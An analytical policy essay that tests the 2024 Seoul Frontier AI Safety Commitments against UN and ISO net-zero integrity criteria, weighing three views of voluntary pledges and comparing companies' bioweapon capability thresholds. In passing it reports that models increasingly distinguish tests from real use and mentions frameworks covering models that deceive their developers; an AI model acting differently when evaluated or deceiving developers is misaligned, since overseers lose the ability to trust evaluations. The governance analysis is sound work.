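# Integrity criteria for voluntary pledges, applied to frontier AI safety commitments

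## The net-zero criteria and the Seoul commitments

Integrity criteria are tests that a voluntary pledge must pass before outsiders have reason to rely on it. Climate policy has produced a detailed set of them. Thousands of companies, investors, cities and regions have promised to reach "net zero", which means cutting their greenhouse gas emissions as close to zero as possible and balancing the rest by permanently removing gas from the atmosphere. In November 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards for industry, and an expert group appointed by the UN Secretary-General both published criteria for such promises.

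In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies voluntarily agreed in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments" from here on) to assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Investors and regulators had already found with net-zero pledges that they could tell little from an announcement alone about whether a company would act on it. Anyone deciding how much weight to put on the Seoul commitments has the same problem.

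### Why net-zero pledges needed tests

The Paris Agreement of 2015 called for a global balance between emissions and removals. Businesses and local governments then adopted the goal themselves, mostly without regulation to hold them to it. The UN High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters* (2022) reported that a third of the world's largest listed businesses had made a net-zero commitment, but only half of those, or about one in six overall, showed how their targets fitted into corporate strategy. Most other businesses had only announced a target, and some had announced only an intention to set one.

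Companies also used "net zero" and "net zero aligned" inconsistently, and the data that might have clarified what they meant was often paywalled, unpublished or in no common format. Rating schemes had multiplied in response, but they varied in rigour and none was generally accepted. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Experts issue guide to prevent net zero greenwashing by non state actors*, describes the expert group's task as dealing with a "surplus of confusion and deficit of credibility".

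The group did not attribute all of this to bad faith. It said some pledgers had underestimated the work or understood net zero differently, while some may have wanted only the good press and never meant to deliver. Many others were trying in earnest but did not know exactly what to do, or lacked the resources. The group feared that the weak pledges would breed cynicism and undermine the organisations doing the work. Because all these pledgers can look much alike on the day of the announcement, most of the group's criteria concern what they publish and do afterwards, when the differences start to show.

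### The UN expert group and its list

According to the United Nations' *Integrity Matters* page, Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Expert Group on 31 March 2022 to draw up stronger and clearer standards for the net-zero pledges of businesses, investors, cities and regions. Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, chaired the 17-member group, whose members all served as individuals. They included Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank; Mary Nichols, who had run California's air regulator; Oumar Tatam Ly, a former prime minister of Mali; Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics; and Amanda Starbuck of the campaign group The Sunrise Project. Some members came from business, including Günther Thallinger, who sat on the board of the insurer Allianz and chaired an alliance of investors with net-zero pledges of their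 own.

Over seven months the members held more than 40 consultations with over 500 organisations and received close to 300 written submissions. They drew heavily on existing voluntary schemes such as the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets. The group launched its report at the COP27 climate conference in Egypt and replaced it ten days later with a version that corrected its statement of the mid-century goal. Members endorsed the report's general thrust but did not claim to be unanimous on every recommendation. The list is therefore based on expert judgement and wide consultation, not on a study of which past pledges companies had kept.

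Five principles stand at the head of it. They are ambition, in the form of large cuts in the near and medium term; integrity, meaning that actions and investments match the commitment; "radical transparency" about plans and progress; credibility, through plans grounded in science and accountability to third parties; and a commitment to equity and justice. The ten recommendations, in brief, are:

1. Announce the pledge in public, through the organisation's leadership, with interim targets and a plan.
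2. Set short-, medium- and long-term targets that cover the full value chain, suppliers and customers included.
3. Use carbon credits on top of the organisation's own interim cuts, never in place of them.
4. Publish a transition plan, update it every five years and report progress every year.
5. Phase out fossil fuels and scale up renewable energy.
6. Align lobbying with the pledge, including lobbying through trade associations.
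7. End deforestation in supply chains, and protect people and nature during the transition.
8. Disclose data, plans and progress annually, with independent third parties verifying the reported cuts.
9. Invest in the energy transition of developing countries.
10. Turn voluntary standards into regulation, starting with large corporate emitters.

Carbon credits, fossil fuels, deforestation and development finance have no close counterpart in AI safety, so recommendations 3, 5, 7 and 9 transfer poorly, apart from their concern for the people whom a transition affects. The other six deal with how an organisation makes a promise that others can check. Recommendation 8 also covers the alliances that pledgers join. The group wanted these alliances to have a transparent process for removing members that do not meet their commitments. Recommendation 10 is for regulators rather than pledgers.

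### What ISO added

ISO, a federation of national standards bodies with one member per country, published its *Net Zero Guidelines* (IWA 42:2022) in the same month as the UN report and aligned their scope with the UN expert group's objectives. The guidelines are an International Workshop Agreement (IWA), a fast format that ISO uses for urgent market needs outside its usual committees. Participants approved the text by consensus at an online workshop hosted by the British Standards Institution. An IWA can last at most six years, after which ISO must withdraw it or convert it into another kind of document.

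The 2022 guidelines supplied common definitions and advice on targets, mitigation plans, reporting and public claims, but they contained no requirements for an auditor to certify against. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, and the guidelines use only the last three. A company could therefore ignore half of the advice without failing a requirement.

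Draft ISO 14060, *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), which ISO developed from the guidelines, introduces "shall" statements. According to ISO's guide to the public consultation, only these statements count when an organisation wants to show conformity. An organisation that fulfils them can make one of four claims, depending on its stage: that it has a net-zero aspiration, has a transition plan, is progressing along its pathway, or has reached net zero. Each claim needs both validation, which checks whether the assumptions behind a plan for the future are reasonable, and verification, which checks whether reported results are reliable.

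Some of the draft's requirements are looser than the earlier advice. The 2022 guidelines gave every organisation a deadline of 2050 at the latest, whereas the draft allows organisations in some countries to aim for a later year, in line with their country's target. The draft also lets a company choose who checks its claims, including its own staff, while the UN expert group called for independent third parties. ISO's rules do not permit its standards to mandate one form of checking. A claim that is "verifiable" in ISO's sense has therefore not necessarily been checked independently.

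The draft is well advanced but unfinished. The British and Colombian standards bodies lead a working group of hundreds of experts, which held 15 international meetings over two years and worked through almost 5,000 comments on earlier versions. ISO (2026) opened a 12-week public consultation on 17 June 2026, in which anyone could comment through a national standards body. Each national body then had one vote. The draft gives 9 September as the last day of voting. The latest entry in the project record for ISO's *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026) is "close of voting", dated 10 September, and gives no result.

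The working group next has to resolve the national comments by consensus. The law firm Linklaters, in *ISO consults on draft international net zero standard* (2026), notes that the group can still change the text before ISO's members vote on it. ISO intends the finished standard to replace the 2022 guidelines. Until it is published, nobody may call the draft an International Standard, and any criterion taken from it is provisional.

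### Who signed at Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after a first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. They announced the commitments on the opening day in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the home country of each of the 16 companies:

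- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral AI
- China: Zhipu.ai

On 7 February 2025 the UK government added four companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. They brought the number of signatories to 20, three of them Chinese. The four companies signed just days before the follow-up summit in Paris, which was the deadline for the only commitment in the text with a set date.

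### The preamble and the definitions

AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a short set of definitions. In the preamble, the signatories commit to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to demonstrate this "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, which took place in France in February 2025. Publishing this framework is the only commitment in the document with a deadline.

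The British government presented the commitments as building on earlier voluntary ones. The preamble allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided they tell the public and give their reasons. It also lists "current best practices" that the signatories affirm, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave or cause harm), protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. No item on the list has a measure of how much is enough.

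The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose models or systems that are highly capable across many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because the comparison is with the best models of the day, a model that counted as frontier AI in May 2024 can fall outside the definition two years later without having changed.

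A safety framework is the document in which an AI company sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The Seoul commitments do not define the term separately, but paragraphs I to VI establish what a framework contains. OpenAI had already adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before Seoul, and the British government expected new frameworks only from companies that had not yet published one.

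### Paragraphs I to VIII

Paragraphs I to V come under the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. Under paragraph I, signatories assess a model's risks throughout its life, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, the context of its use, how well the safeguards work and, again as appropriate, the results of internal and external evaluations.

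Paragraph II contains the central device, thresholds at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company sets its own thresholds, then assesses whether a model has crossed them and how close it has come. Trusted actors, including the company's home government (that of the country where it has its headquarters), should have a say in where the thresholds lie. The company should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. The definitions add the condition that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

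Under paragraph III, the company describes how it will find and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by modifying a system's behaviour or securing unreleased weights. Paragraph IV covers models that reach a threshold anyway. The company continues to develop or deploy such a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The British government put this promise near the top of its announcement, and it is the strongest in the document, although the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. Under paragraph V, the company also commits to keep investing in its ability to do this, and to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards.

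The second outcome, accountability, is covered by a single paragraph, VI, in which signatories promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs, to develop and keep reviewing internal governance, and to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. They do not quantify "sufficient".

The third outcome is transparency to outsiders. Paragraph VII commits companies to public transparency on how they implement paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld information with trusted actors such as their home government. Paragraph VIII commits them to explaining "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence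 to it. Read literally, this wording allows a company that involves nobody to comply by saying so.

ISO's distinction between "shall" and "should" helps in reading these paragraphs. Each outcome opens with what the companies "will" do, but many of the details an outsider would want to check come in later sentences that use "should". In paragraph II, for example, companies "will" set thresholds but "should" explain how they arrived at them. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. The signatories never adopted ISO's vocabulary, so they may not have meant "should" as mere advice. Still, both verbs appear in the same paragraphs, and it seems unlikely that the drafters meant them to have the same force.

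### Two verdicts on each criterion

Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected in May 2024 that the commitments would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Applying the climate criteria is one way to test how far the commitments make that possible. Each criterion gets two verdicts: whether the Seoul text requires it, and whether the signatories meet it in practice.

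A single grade for the Seoul commitments and company practice would hide two kinds of mismatch. A company may neglect something it signed up to, or it may do more than the commitments ask because a law requires it or its own policy goes further. In the second case, the credit should go to the company's practice, and the gap in the Seoul text remains.

The text of the commitments meets a criterion where signatories say they "will" do something definite. It partly meets a criterion where the duty is qualified by "should", "as appropriate" or a broad exception, and does not meet a criterion where it does not address it. For instance, the preamble's deadline for safety frameworks meets a requirement for one dated step but not for a series of them. Practice is harder to grade because 20 companies behave differently and some publish much more than others. The verdict on practice has to describe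 the range among signatories, since the best performer may be an exception.

Net-zero pledges and the Seoul commitments are written differently, which affects every comparison between them. Each organisation writes its own net-zero pledge and sets its own targets, whereas the Seoul commitments are a common text that leaves the substance, especially the thresholds, to each company's safety framework. The framework is therefore the closest AI equivalent of a net-zero transition plan. Where a criterion is missing from the common text but present in some frameworks, it is counted under practice. No published work appears to have applied the UN list to the Seoul text before, and none of the UN, ISO or the signatories has endorsed the verdicts given here.

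## Three views on holding AI pledges to climate standards

Since 2023, AI policy writers have argued about how much to ask of voluntary AI pledges, though they seem not to have debated the UN list itself. Most take one of three positions. Some want AI pledges to pass the same tests as any other promise. Others think the science is too young for fixed tests, so pledges should stay loose enough to improve with practice. Critics of self-regulation argue that even a well-written pledge cannot replace law, and may delay it.

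The implications of each position for climate criteria are inferred here. Its holders were writing about the pledges that the White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024, the Seoul commitments, or the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Companies continue to make new pledges. LaCasse reported in December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

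### Promises that outsiders can check

A company that makes a public promise immediately gains good press and goodwill from governments, but it spends money on the promise only later, if it does the work. Unless outsiders can tell which companies have done the work, a company that ignores its promise keeps the same reputation as one that spent money to fulfill it. This is true of both climate pledges about carbon and AI pledges about biological weapons, which is the main reason to think that integrity criteria carry over from climate to AI.

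*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in the most detail. It warns that a public pledge "can give the illusion" of significant action when a company has changed nothing. A signatory faces no penalty for carrying out only part of its pledge, or for doing so in a way that outsiders can't verify.

The researchers ran into this problem when they tried to score the companies, because the eight White House commitments contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a commitment to prioritise research on societal risks became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had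 done what the indicator described, and the average score was 53%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in that method. The scores measure only disclosed conduct, so a company that did the work without disclosing it scored the same as one that did nothing. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish this information. But outsiders deciding whether to rely on a company's pledge also see only what the company discloses.

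The paper ends in three recommendations for future pledges:

- The wording should be precise. It should state the goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it.
- Pledges should fit the companies that make them. Some signatories in 2023 promised to protect model weights although they largely did not develop models.
- The public should be able to verify the result. Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment, and what they would not have done without it.

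The first and third are close to the UN expert group's demands for definite targets and annual progress reports. The second is harder to apply to the Seoul commitments, because the companies all signed the same text.

Disclosure also carries a risk in AI that has no obvious counterpart in emissions reporting. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Companies also have no right to publish some of what they share with governments or each other. Wang and colleagues accept both points but still think companies could reveal more than they do now without harming their finances, reputation or security.

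People who hold this view can still welcome pledges. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward". When the deadline for safety frameworks arrived in February 2025, his group rated what each signatory had published and found that companies had fallen short. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing biological and cyber misuse and the risk of models that act on their own or deceive their developers. Johnston demanded that every signatory "follow through".

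Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, an early response to the 2023 pledges, also welcomed them but found them vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines. It warned that without civil society oversight the process could become a "narrow compliance exercise". Integrity criteria carry the same risk, since a company can meet every criterion without addressing the main danger.

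### Pledges as prototypes

A company can measure its greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, compare them with last year's and say how far it is from zero. Severe AI risk has no comparable unit, and those who favour flexible pledges think this difference matters more than any similarity between climate and AI pledges. The Seoul preamble, which allows for changes of approach as the science develops, rests on similar thinking.

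Current science gives this view a good deal of support. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but reliable testing before release became harder that year because models more often distinguished tests from real use. In a foreword, India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

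*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), by Holden Karnofsky, proposes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place", with the developer delaying the model if they are not. Karnofsky helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop this idea, which underlies today's safety frameworks. His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a model's advice could give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can do neither, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

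People can agree on this promise even if they disagree about how soon such a model will exist. Those who expect the model soon also expect the safeguards soon, while sceptics expect the promise to require little more than some testing.

Setting a capability threshold is much easier than finding out whether a model has reached it. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they managed to build and release a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty, but these trials are slow and expensive. Most testers instead ask the model questions about biology or chemistry, and treat a poor result as a sign that the danger is still some way off. A good result is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may have memorised the answers. Even a poor result may only mean that the testers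 did not draw out the model's full ability. Karnofsky concludes that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and describes work on these commitments as "experimenting and prototyping".

In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models were not close to the threshold. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The companies acted without an agreed measure, which favours Karnofsky's approach, though each also decided for itself that its safeguards were enough.

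Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, compares AI pledges to airline safety practices in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit in February 2025. Airlines adopted those practices voluntarily before American regulators turned them into rules, and Wildeford sees AI pledges as the same stage in a normal process. He argues that lawmakers who skip this stage risk writing rules that backfire, citing America's environmental review law, which has held up clean energy projects for years. When the first White House pledges appeared, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) that governments and companies can create and refine "soft law" such as these pledges much faster than legislation.

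Pledges can also have legal effects before any AI law exists. Courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do, so a safety practice that spreads through pledges can become the standard they hold developers to. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* added that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, could use the documents that companies produce to honour their pledges. Both effects form part of the case for flexible pledges, yet they depend on definite wording. A regulator can show that a company skipped a test it had promised, but would struggle to show that it did less than was "appropriate".

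Wildeford and Karnofsky both acknowledge limits to their own argument. Wildeford notes that companies can withdraw when they like, that each has a reason to cut corners if its rivals do, and that a catastrophe may leave no chance to learn from failure. Karnofsky expected formal standards and third-party audits to gain ground one to two years after 2024, and thought regulation might be possible "imaginably as soon as two or so years" out. That time has now passed, so anyone who still argues in December 2026 that practices are immature has to say which ones are not ready and why. Some still see room for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the White House accord in many ways a positive step, but also listed questions it left open.

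### Law instead of better pledges

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." On this view, the problem with a voluntary pledge is that the company controls it, which tighter drafting does not change. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the White House accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Shlomit Wagman, writing in Fortune (2026), called the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI "serious efforts" with one structural limitation, that each company sets its own thresholds and level of transparency. A month before the accord, *Harvard Expert* (Farrar, 2026) reported that Alexander Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks governments should regulate AI like any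 other technology and not passively accept it as inevitable.

Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute makes the argument most systematically. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI on six dimensions taken from political theory. One dimension, accountability, has three parts: outsiders can observe what the company does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The paper rates the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) oversight of medical devices that use AI "strong" on accountability, because the FDA reviews the devices before sale, holds advisory hearings and can order recalls. It rates AI companies' voluntary commitments, including those made in Seoul, "failing" on accountability and three other dimensions, the worst result of the six.

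Rost's explanation gives reason to doubt that disclosure can fix pledges. If a company writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, a fuller report only gives outsiders more of the company's own judgement. A six-month progress report like the one Wang and colleagues propose would not create a body that could reject it.

The ratings deserve some caution because Rost assigned them alone, using a framework he designed, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. A voluntary scheme was also bound to score badly on a scale that rewards public authority and enforcement. Rost goes too far in describing self-reporting as the only accountability mechanism, since he separately rates accountability as "adequate" at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested some companies' models before release. But the institute depends on companies for access and cannot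 block a release, so his central point still holds.

A legal requirement would not solve the measurement problem either. Rost observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, whereas an evaluation can show that an AI model has a capability but never that it lacks one. An inspector with legal powers would face the same difficulty as a volunteer, but could demand entry and punish a refusal.

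Whether pledges delay law is less clear. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) quotes Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thought the White House meeting let the government appear to listen while keeping its stance that regulation inhibits innovation. Her view is consistent with delay but does not prove it. California passed a law on audit standards in the same month, so the accord did not stop legislation everywhere. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told critics that the law would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates replied that it would do so only after the damage was done.

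Few on this side would abolish pledges. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Linda Griffin of Mozilla called the 2023 commitments a good but small first step, adding that "a handshake is not enough". In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler urged governments to accept AI executives' offer to set standards jointly, provided that civil society takes part and the resulting standards are binding. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight to back the accord. Karnofsky wants regulation too, so the disagreement is largely about when regulation should come and whether pledges bring it closer. The UN expert group saw no conflict between pledges and regulation, since its list of tests for voluntary pledges ends with a call for regulation.

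### Where the three views part

Six questions separate these positions when someone applies the climate criteria to AI.

- Is there anything to measure? Karnofsky and Rost agree that no test can prove a model safe. Much of what companies promise is conduct, however, and an outsider can establish whether a company ran an external test or published a report. The dispute is over how much such conduct reveals about the risk itself.
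- Do dates and plans make sense? A net-zero target falls due in a given year, while an if-then commitment falls due when a model reaches a given capability, which may come sooner or later than anyone expects. Karnofsky nevertheless wants companies to forecast that moment and staff their safety work to meet it. A six-month progress report needs no forecast at all.
- Who can check? Wang and colleagues want the public to be able to verify pledges, whereas Karnofsky looks to a future profession of qualified auditors. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomes independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. For Rost, a checker who cannot impose consequences does not make a company accountable.
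- Does lobbying count? None of Wang and colleagues' three recommendations mentions it. It matters most to those who see pledges as a route to law, because a company could praise a safeguard in its own framework and lobby against a bill that would require it. Someone who shares Wildeford's worry about premature rules would reply that a company can oppose a bad bill in good faith.
- How may a pledge change? If testing methods improve every year, a company that could never revise its framework would be stuck with outdated ones. Karnofsky would even allow an "escape clause" for a developer whose less careful rivals are about to overtake it. To Rost, revision by the company alone, with no outside body able to object, is a central failure of the system.
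- Do strict tests drive companies away? A voluntary pledge binds only those who choose to sign, and nobody knows how many of the 16 companies would have refused a stricter text at Seoul. Someone who values the pledge as a prototype has reason to keep the entry price low, while a supporter of strict tests could answer that a signature which costs nothing tells outsiders nothing. Legislation would take the choice away from companies within its reach, but Karnofsky warns that patchy enforcement could leave the responsible ones at a disadvantage.

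## Coverage and measurable thresholds

A company with a net-zero pledge has to say how many tonnes it will cut, by when, and which emissions it counts. The UN High-Level Expert Group wants the company's targets to be at least consistent with global emissions halving from their 2020 level by 2030, carbon dioxide reaching net zero by 2050, and all greenhouse gases following soon after. The group took these figures from modelled pathways assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In those pathways, warming stays within 1.5°C or exceeds it by less than 0.1°C.

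Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and cuts its emissions in a straight line to 50,000 tonnes in 2030. It averages 75,000 tonnes a year, or about 750,000 tonnes over the decade. An outsider with the annual figures can see by 2025 whether the company is on track. If the company instead kept emitting 100,000 tonnes a year and made the whole cut in the final year, it would meet the same 2030 target but emit about 975,000 tonnes. This is one reason to set interim targets as well.

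The targets have to be set in total tonnes, because a company that halves its emissions per product while doubling its output has not reduced its emissions. They also have to cover the whole value chain in every country: the company's own emissions (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2), and those of its suppliers and customers (scope 3). If the company in the example closed a factory that emitted 30,000 tonnes a year and bought the same goods from a contractor abroad that emitted just as much, its own emissions would fall by 30% but total emissions would stay the same. Under scope 3, the contractor's emissions would still count towards the company's target. Where a company lacks scope 3 data, the group expects it to explain its estimates or how it is getting the data.

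Recommendation 5 adds outright bans on exploring for new oil and gas fields and on operating coal power plants after 2030 in OECD countries and after 2040 elsewhere. Checking whether a company has closed its coal plants takes no carbon accounting. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain is the same kind of ban.

### Value judgements in the climate numbers

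Climate targets are less purely scientific than they look. In *Science-based targets miss the mark*, Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues (2024) object that companies and campaigns apply global averages from IPCC reports to individual firms and present the result as what science requires.

Reisinger and colleagues object mainly to "grandfathering", which gives larger future allowances to whoever pollutes most today. For example, two steelmakers might have the same output, but one emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and the other 50,000. If both halve their emissions steadily by 2030, the first may emit 750,000 tonnes over the decade and the second only 375,000. Other ways of sharing the cuts, such as an equal allowance per tonne of steel, could fit the same global total, and climate models can't determine which is fair. Reisinger and colleagues found that almost 90% of the companies with 1.5°C targets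 from the Science Based Targets initiative were in advanced economies and less than 1% were in Africa. They infer that most of these companies could and should cut emissions faster than the global average.

They also point out that Race to Zero, a well-known UN-backed campaign, attributed a 2050 net-zero deadline for all greenhouse gases to the scientific consensus, although even the most ambitious pathways don't reach net zero for all gases until around 2070 or later. The UN expert group treats carbon dioxide separately from the other gases. It asks for a "fair share" of the global effort but gives no formula for calculating one. Its 50% figure also depends on a judgement about how much risk to accept. In the IPCC's broader set of 1.5°C pathways, greenhouse gas emissions fall 43% below 2019 levels by 2030. The group arrived at a steeper cut by choosing pathways with a lower chance of overshooting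 1.5°C.

Reisinger and colleagues would keep simple rules, because these stop companies from picking whichever method makes them look best. But they would also allow more methods, require each company to disclose and justify its choice, and have the choices reviewed collectively at regular intervals. They accept that this would make companies harder to compare.

The Seoul commitments already resemble that menu, since each company chooses its own thresholds and should explain them. They lack the collective review and an agreed total with which a reviewer could compare the sum of the companies' choices. The objection also does little to weaken the climate rule as a test of honesty, because someone who thinks 750,000 tonnes is an unfair allowance can still find out whether the company exceeded it.

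### No shared pathway for AI

A company's climate target is derived from a global temperature limit. Governments agree on the limit, scientists estimate how much more the world can emit without exceeding it, modellers spread that amount over the coming decades, and each company takes a share. This works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the shares can be added together.

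Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments has each company set its own thresholds, with no agreed total from which to derive them. In AGORA's copy of the text, thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" to which the company's home government is party. But a treaty such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons themselves, doesn't specify how much help a chatbot may give. AI risks also don't add up across companies the way tonnes of emissions do, because if nine companies guard their models well and a tenth does not, an attacker can use the tenth.

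Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of the company's safety framework, now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Safety frameworks can use two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through the production of a known pathogen. A risk threshold describes an expected level of harm, such as a yearly probability of a disaster. Aviation uses risk thresholds. American regulators allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the Paris summit in February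 2025.

Getting from a capability to a risk takes a calculation along these lines:

extra expected deaths per year = people who try × increase in their chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose a hypothetical model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and a successful attack kills a million people. The model adds 10,000 expected deaths a year if 1,000 people try each year, but only 100 if ten people try. Two assessors could agree on every test of the model and still produce estimates of expected deaths that differ a hundredfold, because neither knows how many people would try.

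This is why most companies prefer capability thresholds, which they can at least test. They still have to judge how much risk is acceptable, but they do so when choosing the capability, where outsiders have more trouble seeing the judgement. The experts in Paris noted that a precise probability can likewise conceal the value judgement behind it.

Some thought AI was too new and too general in its uses for a numerical threshold like aviation's, with too few past incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began discussing thresholds. That seems a fair answer to anyone who would put off setting a threshold indefinitely, but it doesn't provide a number to use today.

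OpenAI has recently moved towards common thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants all developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of the test for whether a model has reached a limit. Perplexity would give the industry a common measure of capability but not of danger, and OpenAI has left open where to set the first limit.

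### One threshold in four frameworks

The frameworks come closest to sharing a threshold on amateurs who want to make biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 signatories. The table below uses its quotations for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so the table quotes its July 2026 text instead.

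| Company | Who gets the help | What they can then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Not stated |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
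| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft ("High" level) | People of medium skill, such as those with a science or engineering education | Develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | Not stated |

All four companies' thresholds describe much the same kind of user, but their wording could lead to different decisions about the same model. A model that helped a novice grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that the novice create a threat. It might not meet Anthropic's, which also requires deploying the weapon, or Microsoft's, which requires delivering it. Google DeepMind's wording mixes capability with risk, so an assessor would need an estimate of expected harm to apply it.

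A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's, also matters because it keeps the threshold in place as technology improves. Without one, a company could argue that its model adds little to what a rival's already offers, and the industry's models could become dangerous without any one of them crossing a threshold. Meta's framework could be read this way because its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

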